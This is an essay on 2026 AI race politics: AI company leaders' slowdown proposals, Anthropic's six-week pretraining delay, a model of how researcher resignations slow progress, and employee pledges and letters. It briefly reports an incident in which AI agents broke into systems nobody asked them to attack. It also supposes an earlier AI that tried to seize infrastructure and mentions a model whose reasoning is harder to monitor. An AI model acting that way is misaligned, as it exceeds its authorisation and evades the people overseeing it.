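Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. If their leaders lacked only assurance about one another, this should have helped a great deal. But Altman matched only the step that Anthropic was already taking alone, and Musk expected research to go on as before. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

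President Trump also said no. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan.

A company can support a slowdown without fearing AI, because competitors often like agreements to compete less. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown would suit AI companies because each new model costs far more than the last, and investors could more easily see how a slower company would make a profit. UA.News reports his view in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language article on OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals to slow AI development. Some readers also took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's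 share sale.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, sees an attempt to write rules that giant companies can afford and small ones can't. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, while people are arguing about AI regulation in public and mostly distrust the industry.

The content of the proposals gives some evidence about motive. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he thinks a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably ask for the opposite. However, Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched these positions.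 In October, a draft of a bill it was promoting in Congress became public, and one of its chief lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part about whether federal law would override state law.

OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with a serious effort to bind everyone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios. OpenAI had also suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, but three and a half years later there was no such limit.

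### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement that no accident or suspected accident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, the delay would use up nearly half of such a lead.

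Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress over the year as it had the year before.

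Tech Trenches gave several reasons for doubt. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or would see when pretraining started. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. It also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The newsletter's author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

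Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, so investors apparently didn't see the delay as a disaster. But the rise is poor evidence that the announcement was a sales pitch, because a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy its shares.

The aim of preventing theft also complicates the case, because a model's weights are among an AI company's most valuable possessions and its leaders would want to protect them even if they weren't worried about extinction. The work on alignment and the transfer of so many engineers are harder to explain by commercial interest. On balance, the delay counts against the idea that leaders slow down only after accidents. It also shows that competition doesn't rule out every unilateral delay, at least for a company with as much money as Anthropic, which Mowshowitz says has $131 billion on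 hand.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable. He wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies. The wait Anthropic has accepted alone is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter of what he would accept if rivals had to do the same. If he means it, competition has a large effect on how long he is willing to wait. A skeptic could reply that proposing 90 days is easy when Congress may never act.

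In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons, only the first of which depends on rivals: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he wrote, "we would stop".

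In January, Amodei agreed that a pause by every competitor would be better for the world. That is compatible with his November statement if he meant in November that America should not pause while China continued, or if in January he had only a short pause in mind. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone who matters joined it, and suspects he would say no. If Mowshowitz is right, competition explains how fast Anthropic builds AI, but not its decision to build it.

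### Why the executives have not arranged a pause

Months before these announcements, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what was stopping the people in charge from pausing. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity, and all four are rich, powerful and clever. One is a former world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. Grace asked whether, if the four agreed to pause, they couldn't win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the agreement. She also asked whether they had tried calling the leader of China, if they needed him. She didn't think they were trying as hard as they could.

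Checking that everyone had paused would be difficult, but METR's review suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal about how fast a company is moving. Mowshowitz says that AI companies have not given evaluators as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI has begun to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step toward a shared measure of capability, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently. The four executives could do much to solve these problems, since they decide what evaluators may see and what their companies publish.

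Cooperation with China is harder, in part because of the terms American companies are offering. Amodei wants international cooperation on safety but also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a request that China stay behind. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Even so, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

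But the Chinese threat is a better argument against a long pause than against a short one. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is nine months, all the American companies could stop for three months and still be six months ahead, even if Chinese companies carried on at full speed. If they stopped for longer, they would lose much of their lead.

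Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to a private deal. Competitors who agree to slow down together could be breaking the law against cartels. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei has written that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. This is a good reason why four executives can't just agree privately to slow down, but any of them could still ask Congress for an exemption or support laws that would bind them all.

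A law to slow AI needs support in Washington, where Trump and his Treasury secretary have both opposed a slowdown. Lotz expects the balance of power there to shift soon and notes that calls for restrictions are growing. So the executives may have a better chance of getting such a law in 2027 than they had when Grace wrote.

A commenter on *an easy coordination problem*, a copy of her essay on a discussion site, suggested that the executives have less power than it seems. In the commenter's view, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis hold "borrowed" power, which investors and boards could take back if AI progress stopped, and Musk owns more of what he controls but still needs capital. Anthropic is a partial exception. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that a special share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, so shareholders might not be able to remove Amodei for pausing.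 But Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it would have trouble paying for if its revenue stopped growing.

The executives may also distrust each other, or prefer to gamble. Musk and Altman made a deal when they founded OpenAI, and it ended in court. Another commenter imagined Anthropic and OpenAI choosing between splitting the world's resources equally and competing for all of them. If they competed, each would have a 49% chance of getting everything, and there would be a 2% chance of destroying the world. Splitting would give each company slightly more on average, but an ambitious founder might find half the world disappointing and choose to compete.

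A third commenter thought leaders would pause only if they became truly afraid. Events since April partly support this, because Amodei named the attack on Hugging Face as one of the two things that changed his mind.

However, he changed his mind only about the pace. Amodei thinks a pause is undesirable, and in November Altman and Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". This answers much of Grace's question. At least two of her four executives haven't arranged a pause because they don't want one, although both say they want to slow down and that competition makes this difficult.

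### If a board were nearly certain

In 2024 a participant in a training program for AI safety researchers argued on LessWrong that AI companies are not really trapped in a suicidal race. In the participant's hypothetical, Google DeepMind is about to start what it expects to be the last training run before AGI. Everyone knows the danger is real because an earlier AI tried and failed to take control of important infrastructure. Hassabis convinces every board member of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that the next model will almost certainly destroy humanity. The board can then continue or drop out of the race.

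If a company's directors were sure enough that AI would lead to disaster, the author expected the company to drop out whatever other companies did, because the directors would otherwise help cause their own deaths. They might continue if some of them thought that AI replacing humanity was not bad, but the author found this unlikely. On this view, companies race because their leaders aren't sure enough that disaster will follow.

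This argument is convincing if a board is nearly certain of disaster, because it would then be in something like Grace's suicide race, where a rival's decision to build is no reason to build too. It is much less convincing if the board puts the risk at 25%, because such a board could be sincerely worried and still race a rival that refused to stop.

The author conceded that no real board is likely to get such a clear warning. Directors would have to judge from incomplete evidence, some of it from staff whose careers depend on the project. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI came to seem impossible has the same weakness. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't.

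The attack on Hugging Face was a mild version of the warning in the story, because AI agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI paused part of its work in response, then released GPT-6 Astra in September. An accident can frighten a company's leaders and still leave them far from certain, particularly if nobody gets hurt and engineers can fix the security hole that made it possible.

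## How much one person's refusal slows AI progress

When an engineer quits a frontier AI company, the company loses her work. But it can hire someone else, her colleagues can take over her projects, and the chips she used go on running. A rough estimate of how much AI progress slows when people leave multiplies four numbers:

slowdown ≈ share of research effort withdrawn × relative productivity × (1 − replacement rate) × sensitivity of progress to research labor

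The share withdrawn is the fraction of the field's researchers who leave. Relative productivity is the leavers' average contribution divided by the average researcher's, so it is 1 for a typical group. The replacement rate is the fraction of the leavers' contribution that new hires and colleagues compensate for. Sensitivity is the percentage by which progress slows when research labor falls by 1%.

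Suppose 10% of researchers leave, they have average productivity, companies replace half of their contribution, and sensitivity is 0.4. The slowdown is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%, which would put the field about a week behind after a year. These inputs are illustrative, and the 0.4 in particular is a guess. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input, with its value in the example | Lower slowdown | Higher slowdown |
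|---|---|---|
| Relative productivity (1) | 1% if it is 0.5 | 10% if it is 5 |
| Replacement rate (50%) | 0.2% if it is 95% | 4% if it is 0% |
| Sensitivity (0.4) | 0.5% if it is 0.1 | 4% if it is 0.8 |

When a large and fairly typical group of researchers refuses to work on AI, the slowdown depends most on how much of their work companies can replace, especially when that share is high. Raising the share from 50% to 55% cuts the slowdown by a tenth, but raising it from 90% to 95% cuts it in half. People who call abstention futile usually assume that companies can replace nearly all of a departing researcher's work. If companies can replace only most of it, the slowdown is several times larger.

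One person's refusal slows AI progress very little. If the field has 10,000 researchers and an average one leaves, progress slows by 0.002%, a delay of about ten minutes over a year. Someone who judges by results might still care about ten minutes. If each year of delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, ten minutes would lower it by about two in ten million, which equals about 1,600 lives saved on average. That is twice the benefit Wen expected from resigning in the earlier example. But the delay helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer.

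### The best researchers

Researchers differ enormously in how much they contribute. In *Vim vs. VSCode*, a page of short posts, Coelho asked how many researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI progress over the next year. Coelho assumed that someone who knows the field well picks the best people to remove, and that companies can hire replacements immediately.

One person who replied guessed that between 25 and 1,000 people, and probably no more than 250, would have to leave to halve the pace of AI progress. They said they had no special knowledge and were poorly calibrated. They started from about 25,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a figure that roughly doubles the companies' headcounts to allow for growth. They assumed that the top 1%, or 250 people, contribute far more than everyone else, and concluded that losing the best 100 of those would roughly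 halve the pace.

Coelho asked whether it is reasonable to assume a field of 10,000 people in which a fifth do 80% of the work. If the same rule holds within that fifth, and again within its top fifth, then 80 people, or 0.8% of the field, do 51% of the work, each contributing 64 times the average. Losing all of them would remove about half of the field's research labor, which seems to support the guess.

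But losing half the research labor halves the pace only if sensitivity is 1. The four-number estimate works only for small changes. For large ones, a common assumption is that the pace varies with research labor raised to the power of the sensitivity. If sensitivity is 0.4 and companies replace nobody, losing these 80 people cuts the pace to 0.49^0.4, or about 75% of what it was. If companies replace half of what those people contributed, the pace falls to 89%. To halve the pace at that sensitivity, the field would have to lose 82% of its research labor. The guess of 100 people is therefore much too low, unless progress depends almost entirely on research labor or the top hundred do over 80% of the work.

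The same reply cited a report that about 50 top staff had left OpenAI and suggested this might already have halved the company's pace. Even if it did, the field would have slowed by much less, because people who leave one AI company often join another. In June 2026, for example, Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports. Shazeer co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his startup's team.

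A company is unlikely to pay that much for people it could easily replace. But it is paying partly for an advantage over its rivals, so the price overstates how much the field would lose if Shazeer retired. When he moved to OpenAI, the field lost none of his skill.

Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that strong institutions do more for science than any single star researcher. It cites the team that first detected gravitational waves, and notes that such advances draw on decades of shared data, methods and software. The article is about where to spend money and doesn't measure what happens when a star leaves, but it gives good reason to doubt that anyone alone contributes 64 times the average.

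If some people contribute much more than others, the estimate depends most on who leaves. Assuming half of the lost work is replaced and a sensitivity of 0.4, losing one of the 80 top contributors would delay a year's progress by about 11 hours, while losing someone from the bottom four-fifths would delay it by less than three minutes.

### Scientists who died or lost their posts

In *Superstar Extinction*, the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied how the sudden deaths of 112 eminent, still-active life scientists affected their coauthors' research. They compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthors had not died. After a star's death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Each star had an average of 47 coauthors, so their combined output fell by roughly what two to four of them would normally produce.

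This loss is separate from the loss of the star's own work, and it was largest for coauthors who worked on closely related subjects. Close and recent collaborators did not reliably suffer more than others, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of replacing a skill the team had lost could not explain the decline. They think the coauthors lost a source of ideas. A measure of relative productivity that counts only a researcher's own results would therefore understate what her colleagues lose when she leaves.

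A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), followed whole fields instead of coauthors. It found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more. A working-paper version puts that increase at 8% on average. These outsiders' articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and the results suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star.

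Together the two studies show that a scientist can be irreplaceable to her collaborators even as other people bring other ideas into her field. AI might work the same way if a company's leading researcher had been blocking approaches her colleagues wanted to try. But outsiders can't use a frontier AI company's chips until the company hires them, whereas a biologist can simply start publishing on a new subject.

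The mass dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany is closer to workers leaving an institution. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared it with the bombing of research buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10% of human capital (scientists and their abilities) reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations. The loss persisted, and it was worst in departments that lost star scientists. Losing 10% of physical capital reduced output by a quarter as much, and departments recovered.

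If German departments had found equally good replacements, their output should have recovered after the dismissals too. The result is evidence against replacement rates near 100%, though it doesn't provide a specific rate for the estimate. Universities under a dictatorship also had far fewer people to recruit from than an AI company that can offer millions of dollars to people anywhere in the world.

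In an online exchange about helping AI researchers leave the field, someone asked what would stop companies from hiring new ones, since many people want technology jobs. The reply was that a skilled researcher and a new hire are not interchangeable, so progress would still slow. Replacement also takes time. If a company needs six months to find and train someone just as good, it loses six months of work.

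How quickly a successor can take over also depends on what the departing researcher leaves behind. In *The returns to physical capital*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied laboratories damaged by accidents and similar events. Scientists who lost specialized equipment and material they had built up for their own research produced less for a long time afterwards, while those who lost only generic equipment recovered. An AI researcher who quits leaves her code, data and testing tools with the company, so her successor doesn't have to rebuild them.

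### Chips and AI systems

The evidence from Germany concerns a time when much research needed little equipment, whereas AI companies can't test most of their ideas without large numbers of chips. Suppose a company's researchers propose 60 experiments a month and it has enough computing power for 50. If a researcher who usually proposes six resigns, her colleagues still propose 54, so the company still runs 50. It loses only to the extent that her experiments would have been better than the ones that replace them.

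This is why sensitivity is probably below 1. At 0.4, a company that doubled its research staff without buying more chips would make progress only about 32% faster. Sensitivity would be lower if a shortage of chips held back nearly all research, and higher if companies had chips to spare and too few people with good ideas for using them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers care deeply about access to computing power when they choose an employer, which suggests even they can't get as much as they want.

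Scarce chips can also make a few people more valuable, because when each experiment is very expensive, the company needs someone who can tell which ones to run. If the researcher who resigned usually proposed the best experiments, the company would still run 50 a month but learn less from them.

Refusing to work on AI could slow progress even less if AI systems do research. According to Axios, some researchers worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI takes over more model development. Amodei has said that AI helps build its own successors. If AI could do half of the research on its own, the sensitivity of progress to human labor might fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and losing 10% of researchers would slow progress by 1% instead of 2%.

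One researcher's refusal could slow progress more while AI systems still need supervision. If a researcher who directs twenty AI agents refuses to continue, and nobody else knows how to direct them, the company loses their work as well as hers. But a colleague may learn to direct them within a few weeks, possibly with help from AI systems. So the work of people who direct AI agents may become more valuable but also easier to replace.

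Someone who wants to slow AI by withholding her labor has reason to do it before AI can do her job. Waiting makes more sense for someone who hopes to influence how her company uses AI that capable, because the most important decisions may not have been made yet.

### Indifferent colleagues and rivals who react

If all 200 worried workers left the field of 1,000 in the earlier example, with the other inputs unchanged, progress would slow by 4%, or about two weeks in a year. If only 100 left, it would slow by about 2%. Because the people who remain don't change their plans, the effect is roughly proportional to the share who leave.

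On these numbers, the strong form of the indifference explanation, that the field would go on at much the same pace, holds. It holds less well if worried researchers are unusually productive, as Marks's remark about senior developers might suggest. If each of the 200 contributed twice the average, progress would slow by about 8%, or a month in a year. If companies also couldn't replace any of them and sensitivity were 0.8, the field would still continue, but progress would slow by about a third, which is too much for the strong form to hold.

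Competition makes the result harder to predict because developers react to one another. Suppose three equally large companies compete, the field's pace is the average of theirs, and departures slow one of them by 3%.

- If the other two carry on as before, the field slows by 1%.
- If each of them slows by 1% because it no longer has to work as hard to keep up, the field slows by about 1.7%.
- If each speeds up by 1% because it sees a chance to get ahead, the field slows by only 0.3%.
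- If each speeds up by more than 1.5%, the departures make AI progress faster.

Gan's model of three labs supports the second case, since when one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, though by less. But the model assumes that all the labs fully understand the danger. Rivals that didn't fully understand it would be more likely to treat the departures as an opportunity.

A refusal could affect safety as well as pace. In the laboratory race described earlier, people who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A company that has just lost some of its best staff might likewise test its models less, so progress could slow a little while the danger grew. And if worried people prefer to work for the most careful developer, their departure could help a less careful one take the lead.

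An ordinary employee's departure won't lead any rival to change its plans, because the delay is only ten minutes. Rivals' reactions matter more when someone like Shazeer or a large group leaves, and a worried researcher in that position could reasonably want to know what rivals would do before deciding whether to leave.

### What happens to the people who stay

The strongest case against leaving concerns the people who remain. In an online discussion of a proposed pledge for safety staff, one participant argued that if some worried researchers quit and most unworried ones stayed, progress would slow by 1% and the field's awareness of risk would fall by 10%. According to another comment on the same side, an average replacement would be slightly less competent than the person who left and much less aware of the risk.

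The participant didn't show how they got the two figures, but the estimate can reproduce them. If 50 of the 400 worried people in a field of 1,000 leave and companies hire 25 unworried people, progress slows by 1% and the worried share falls from 40% to 35.9%, a drop of about a tenth. If only 200 people were worried at first, the same departures and hires would reduce the worried share by 23%. So the claim is plausible and may understate the loss of awareness.

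The 1% and 10% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that leaving is a bad trade. That depends on what a worried colleague accomplishes. Commenters in this and a similar discussion suggested that worried staff can keep track of what the company is doing, expose reckless conduct, and get capabilities researchers to take the danger more seriously by having lunch with them every day. With fewer such people, companies might disclose less about accidents and be less supportive of regulation or a pause.

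A critic replied that this ignores how people could use the same effort to speak and organize against the company from outside. The critic wanted society to make AI development unattractive, as it had done with nuclear power, so that talented people would be ashamed to join. That would also take new laws and wider public opposition. The participant who gave the 1% figure didn't object to laws and campaigns, only to driving the most worried researchers out of the field.

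They also disagreed about whether safety work inside AI companies helps at all. The critic cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare its outputs. Researchers presented it as safety work, but it also made models much more useful and, in the critic's view, sped up the race. The other side answered that future alignment methods will also make models more capable, so anyone who avoids contributing to capabilities will contribute nothing to alignment either.

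Someone else in the discussion guessed that a unit of safety work does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm. If so, a safety researcher should stay even if her work advances capabilities a lot. But the guess is about useful safety work, and the OpenAI employee who proposed the pledge thought the average safety work at AI companies was probably harmful.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against joining a frontier company for a different reason. It credits the companies with valuable alignment research but says that they put far more effort into making AI powerful, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. People who dismiss resignations because one person hardly matters should apply the same reasoning to one person who stays, since a worried employee may talk to dozens of colleagues without changing any decisions.

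A participant in another discussion doubted that a mass resignation of alignment researchers would embarrass companies that point to their work as proof of responsibility. To a policymaker, much of the ordinary work of getting models to do what people want looks like alignment research. Most of the people doing that work don't think much about extinction and wouldn't leave, so a company could present them as its safety staff.

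### Kokotajlo and Coxon

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, so his resignation in 2024 withdrew no capabilities work and, by that estimate, slowed AI progress by roughly nothing. But it did remove a worried person from the company, one of many who left. Fortune (2024) reported that, by his count, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who once focused on long-term risks had left within several months. Even if these departures were a very small part of OpenAI's workforce, they could have removed a large part of its internal opposition.

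Kokotajlo then became far better known than he had been at OpenAI. He leads the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used. The critic in the pledge discussion thinks he did more good by quitting than he could have done by staying. That may well be right, but his prominence makes his case a poor guide to what a typical resignation achieves. Few people could name most of the others who left in 2024.

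Coxon worked on capabilities. His leaving would delay a year's progress by about ten minutes if he was an average researcher, or by several hours if he was one of the best. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he acknowledged that his resignation alone would not slow the race and presented it as another insider's voice.

Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, was preparing to brief other senators on AI's dangers. Axios reports that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger, a senior colleague who had not left, backed it. That support made it harder for outsiders to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

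Timing also helped the post spread. The newsletter Interconnects reports that people asked for help sharing it on the morning it appeared, and that Kokotajlo was a guest on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. It looked like a well-executed media campaign, but according to the newsletter, probably nobody involved knew it would spread so far. A researcher deciding whether to resign can't count on similar luck, and the public may pay less attention to each new warning.

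Even a small influence on policy can slow AI more than the loss of one researcher's work. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. If his resignation deserves 1% of the credit, it delayed Anthropic by about ten hours. If Anthropic accounts for a third of the field's pace, that is roughly three hours for the field, compared with ten minutes from losing an average researcher's work. The 1% is invented, and Amodei named other reasons for wanting to slow down. But nearly all of the plausible effect of Coxon's leaving comes from what he said and what other people then did.

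Coxon seems to have wanted that. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, says that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but left believing that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish, he was optimistic that American companies could agree on a pace after the attack on Hugging Face. He urged researchers to consider demanding different conditions instead of telling themselves that AI is coming anyway.

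Employees can make such demands without resigning, as Hubinger's example suggests. They keep their access and can speak again later, but their employer may punish or ignore them. Resigning is a greater sacrifice and can show that someone means what he says, though only once. Some worried people have joined AI companies instead. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the week Coxon resigned. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment.

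A board member has far more influence over a company than most employees, so Christiano's choice is a poor guide for an ordinary researcher. The estimate favors leaving most clearly for a very productive capabilities researcher who has little say over safety and is willing to explain publicly why she left. It favors staying for a safety researcher whose work is useful and whose managers listen to her. For an average engineer who would leave quietly, both the delay and the lost influence are so small that her decision may depend more on whether she thinks the work is wrong.

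## Pledges and letters by which employees could hold back together

An engineer who would walk out with 500 colleagues may have no reason to walk out alone, since she would lose her salary and barely slow the field. A conditional pledge is meant to solve this problem by having each person promise to stop work only if enough others make the same promise. Until then, everyone keeps working.

This suits people in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, an engineer might be glad that 500 colleagues are walking out and still prefer to keep working and collect her pay, so a pledge that included her would need a penalty for breaking it.

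### A proposal for a walkout

In May 2026, a LessWrong user proposed a conditional pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*. Signers would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier company signed. They could take unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety work. The user left K and N open, and wanted to survey employees first to find a version they would accept. The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed to halt their own work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life.

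Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. A website would show a running total for each company, under a label such as "Org A", and would reveal the signers' names only if every company reached N. Publishing the names would discourage signers from breaking the promise, because colleagues could see who had signed and stayed at work.

The proposer had no way to check that a signer really works at, say, OpenAI without OpenAI finding out, and doubted that anyone can verify a work email address without any risk. A leak could get people fired, but if the site checked loosely, outsiders could inflate the totals.

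Even with perfect secrecy, signers would face retaliation once the walkout began. Some couldn't afford months without pay. About two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, and a researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses her job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. If her company fired her on the first day of a three-month walkout, she might have to leave the country before it ended. Staff at Chinese companies could face punishments worse than dismissal.

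Some people who sign the pledge would also give up much less than others. A safety researcher could sign it, keep doing the same job and withdraw no capabilities work, so the number of signatures might overstate the size of the walkout.

The proposer thought the pledge could help even if it failed, because a low total would undermine the argument that the industry can regulate itself. That may be true, but a politician could just as easily conclude that AI researchers aren't very worried. The proposer already suspected that the public thinks this because researchers keep working on AI.

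One reader doubted that researchers are the bottleneck, since progress might depend mostly on computing power and data. The reader also guessed that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need help from staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The proposer replied that a walkout would still slow progress, but agreed that researchers may be losing their chance to have a major effect.

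### How many people have to sign

Suppose a company has 100 equally productive researchers. The worried ones would walk out and give up three months' pay, but only if the walkout cut the company's research output by at least 20%. How many must sign the pledge depends on how much of the missing work their colleagues can cover.

| Worried researchers | Missing work that colleagues cover | Signers required for a 20% cut | What happens |
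|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Half | 40 | The pledge can succeed with ten people to spare |
| 20 | Half | 40 | The pledge fails even if every worried researcher signs |
| 20 | None | 20 | The pledge succeeds only if every worried researcher signs |

The second case is a smaller version of the earlier field of 200 worried workers and 800 indifferent ones. A promise that depends on 40 signatures never takes effect, so nobody loses any pay and nothing slows down.

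A higher target can be easier to reach than a lower one. Suppose that of the 50 worried researchers, 15 would join a walkout of at least 20 people, another 25 would join one of at least 30, and the last 10 would join only if all 50 did. With a target of 20, only 15 people sign and the pledge fails. With a target of 30, 40 people sign and it succeeds. With a target of 50, everyone is willing to sign, but the pledge fails if even one person is on holiday or loses her nerve. This is a good reason to do the survey before setting the target.

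The proposed pledge would take effect only if N people signed at each of seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The company with the fewest worried staff could therefore prevent it from taking effect at all the others. If thousands of people signed at the first four companies but nobody did at xAI, all of them would stay at work. Without this requirement, the pledge would be easier to trigger, but it would slow down the companies where people worry most and let the others catch up.

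### Organizing under labor law

Employees might need fewer signatures if their companies can't do without the people who sign. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* makes this case for labor organizing, with or without a formal union. US law gives some protection to two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, and a company can't fire them simply for organizing or for striking over those conditions. Some safety demands count as demands about working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers and more staff for safety teams. Demands about AI that improves itself may count too, because such AI would take over the researchers' own jobs.

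Workers who strike over something else lose the legal protection, but according to the essay, top researchers hardly need it, because each is worth tens of millions of dollars and a company that fired a dozen of them would harm itself and make national news. That is plausible for those researchers, but it should do little to reassure ordinary engineers, whom companies can replace more easily.

Organized employees might also be able to make agreements that their employers can't. Felstead (2026) points out that antitrust law may prevent companies from agreeing to pause together, and says that deals between unions get less scrutiny. In Felstead's hypothetical example, Sam Altman orders his researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's organizers could then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would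 strike to stop Anthropic from building it. But a court might not treat a deal to slow research across several companies as an ordinary labor matter.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is already helping employees who want to organize. *Gambling with our lives* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times, says that after Jacob Coxon resigned, some AI workers urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards exist. Six people told the reporters about these appeals, but the report doesn't say how many workers made them or whether any threatened to stop work.

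### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, over a thousand AI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the largest collective act by AI employees so far. Signing did not require them to give anything up. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" with which people could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

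The site listed 1,171 signatories on 29 July, and by early August the blogger Willison gave the number as 1,324. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's comparison of the signatures on 28 July with each company's employee count on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
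| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | about 26,300 |

The DeepMind share is probably too high, because the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. But senior researchers, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed at a far higher rate than 4%. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. If hardly anyone there signed a request this mild, a walkout that required N of its staff would have had little chance.

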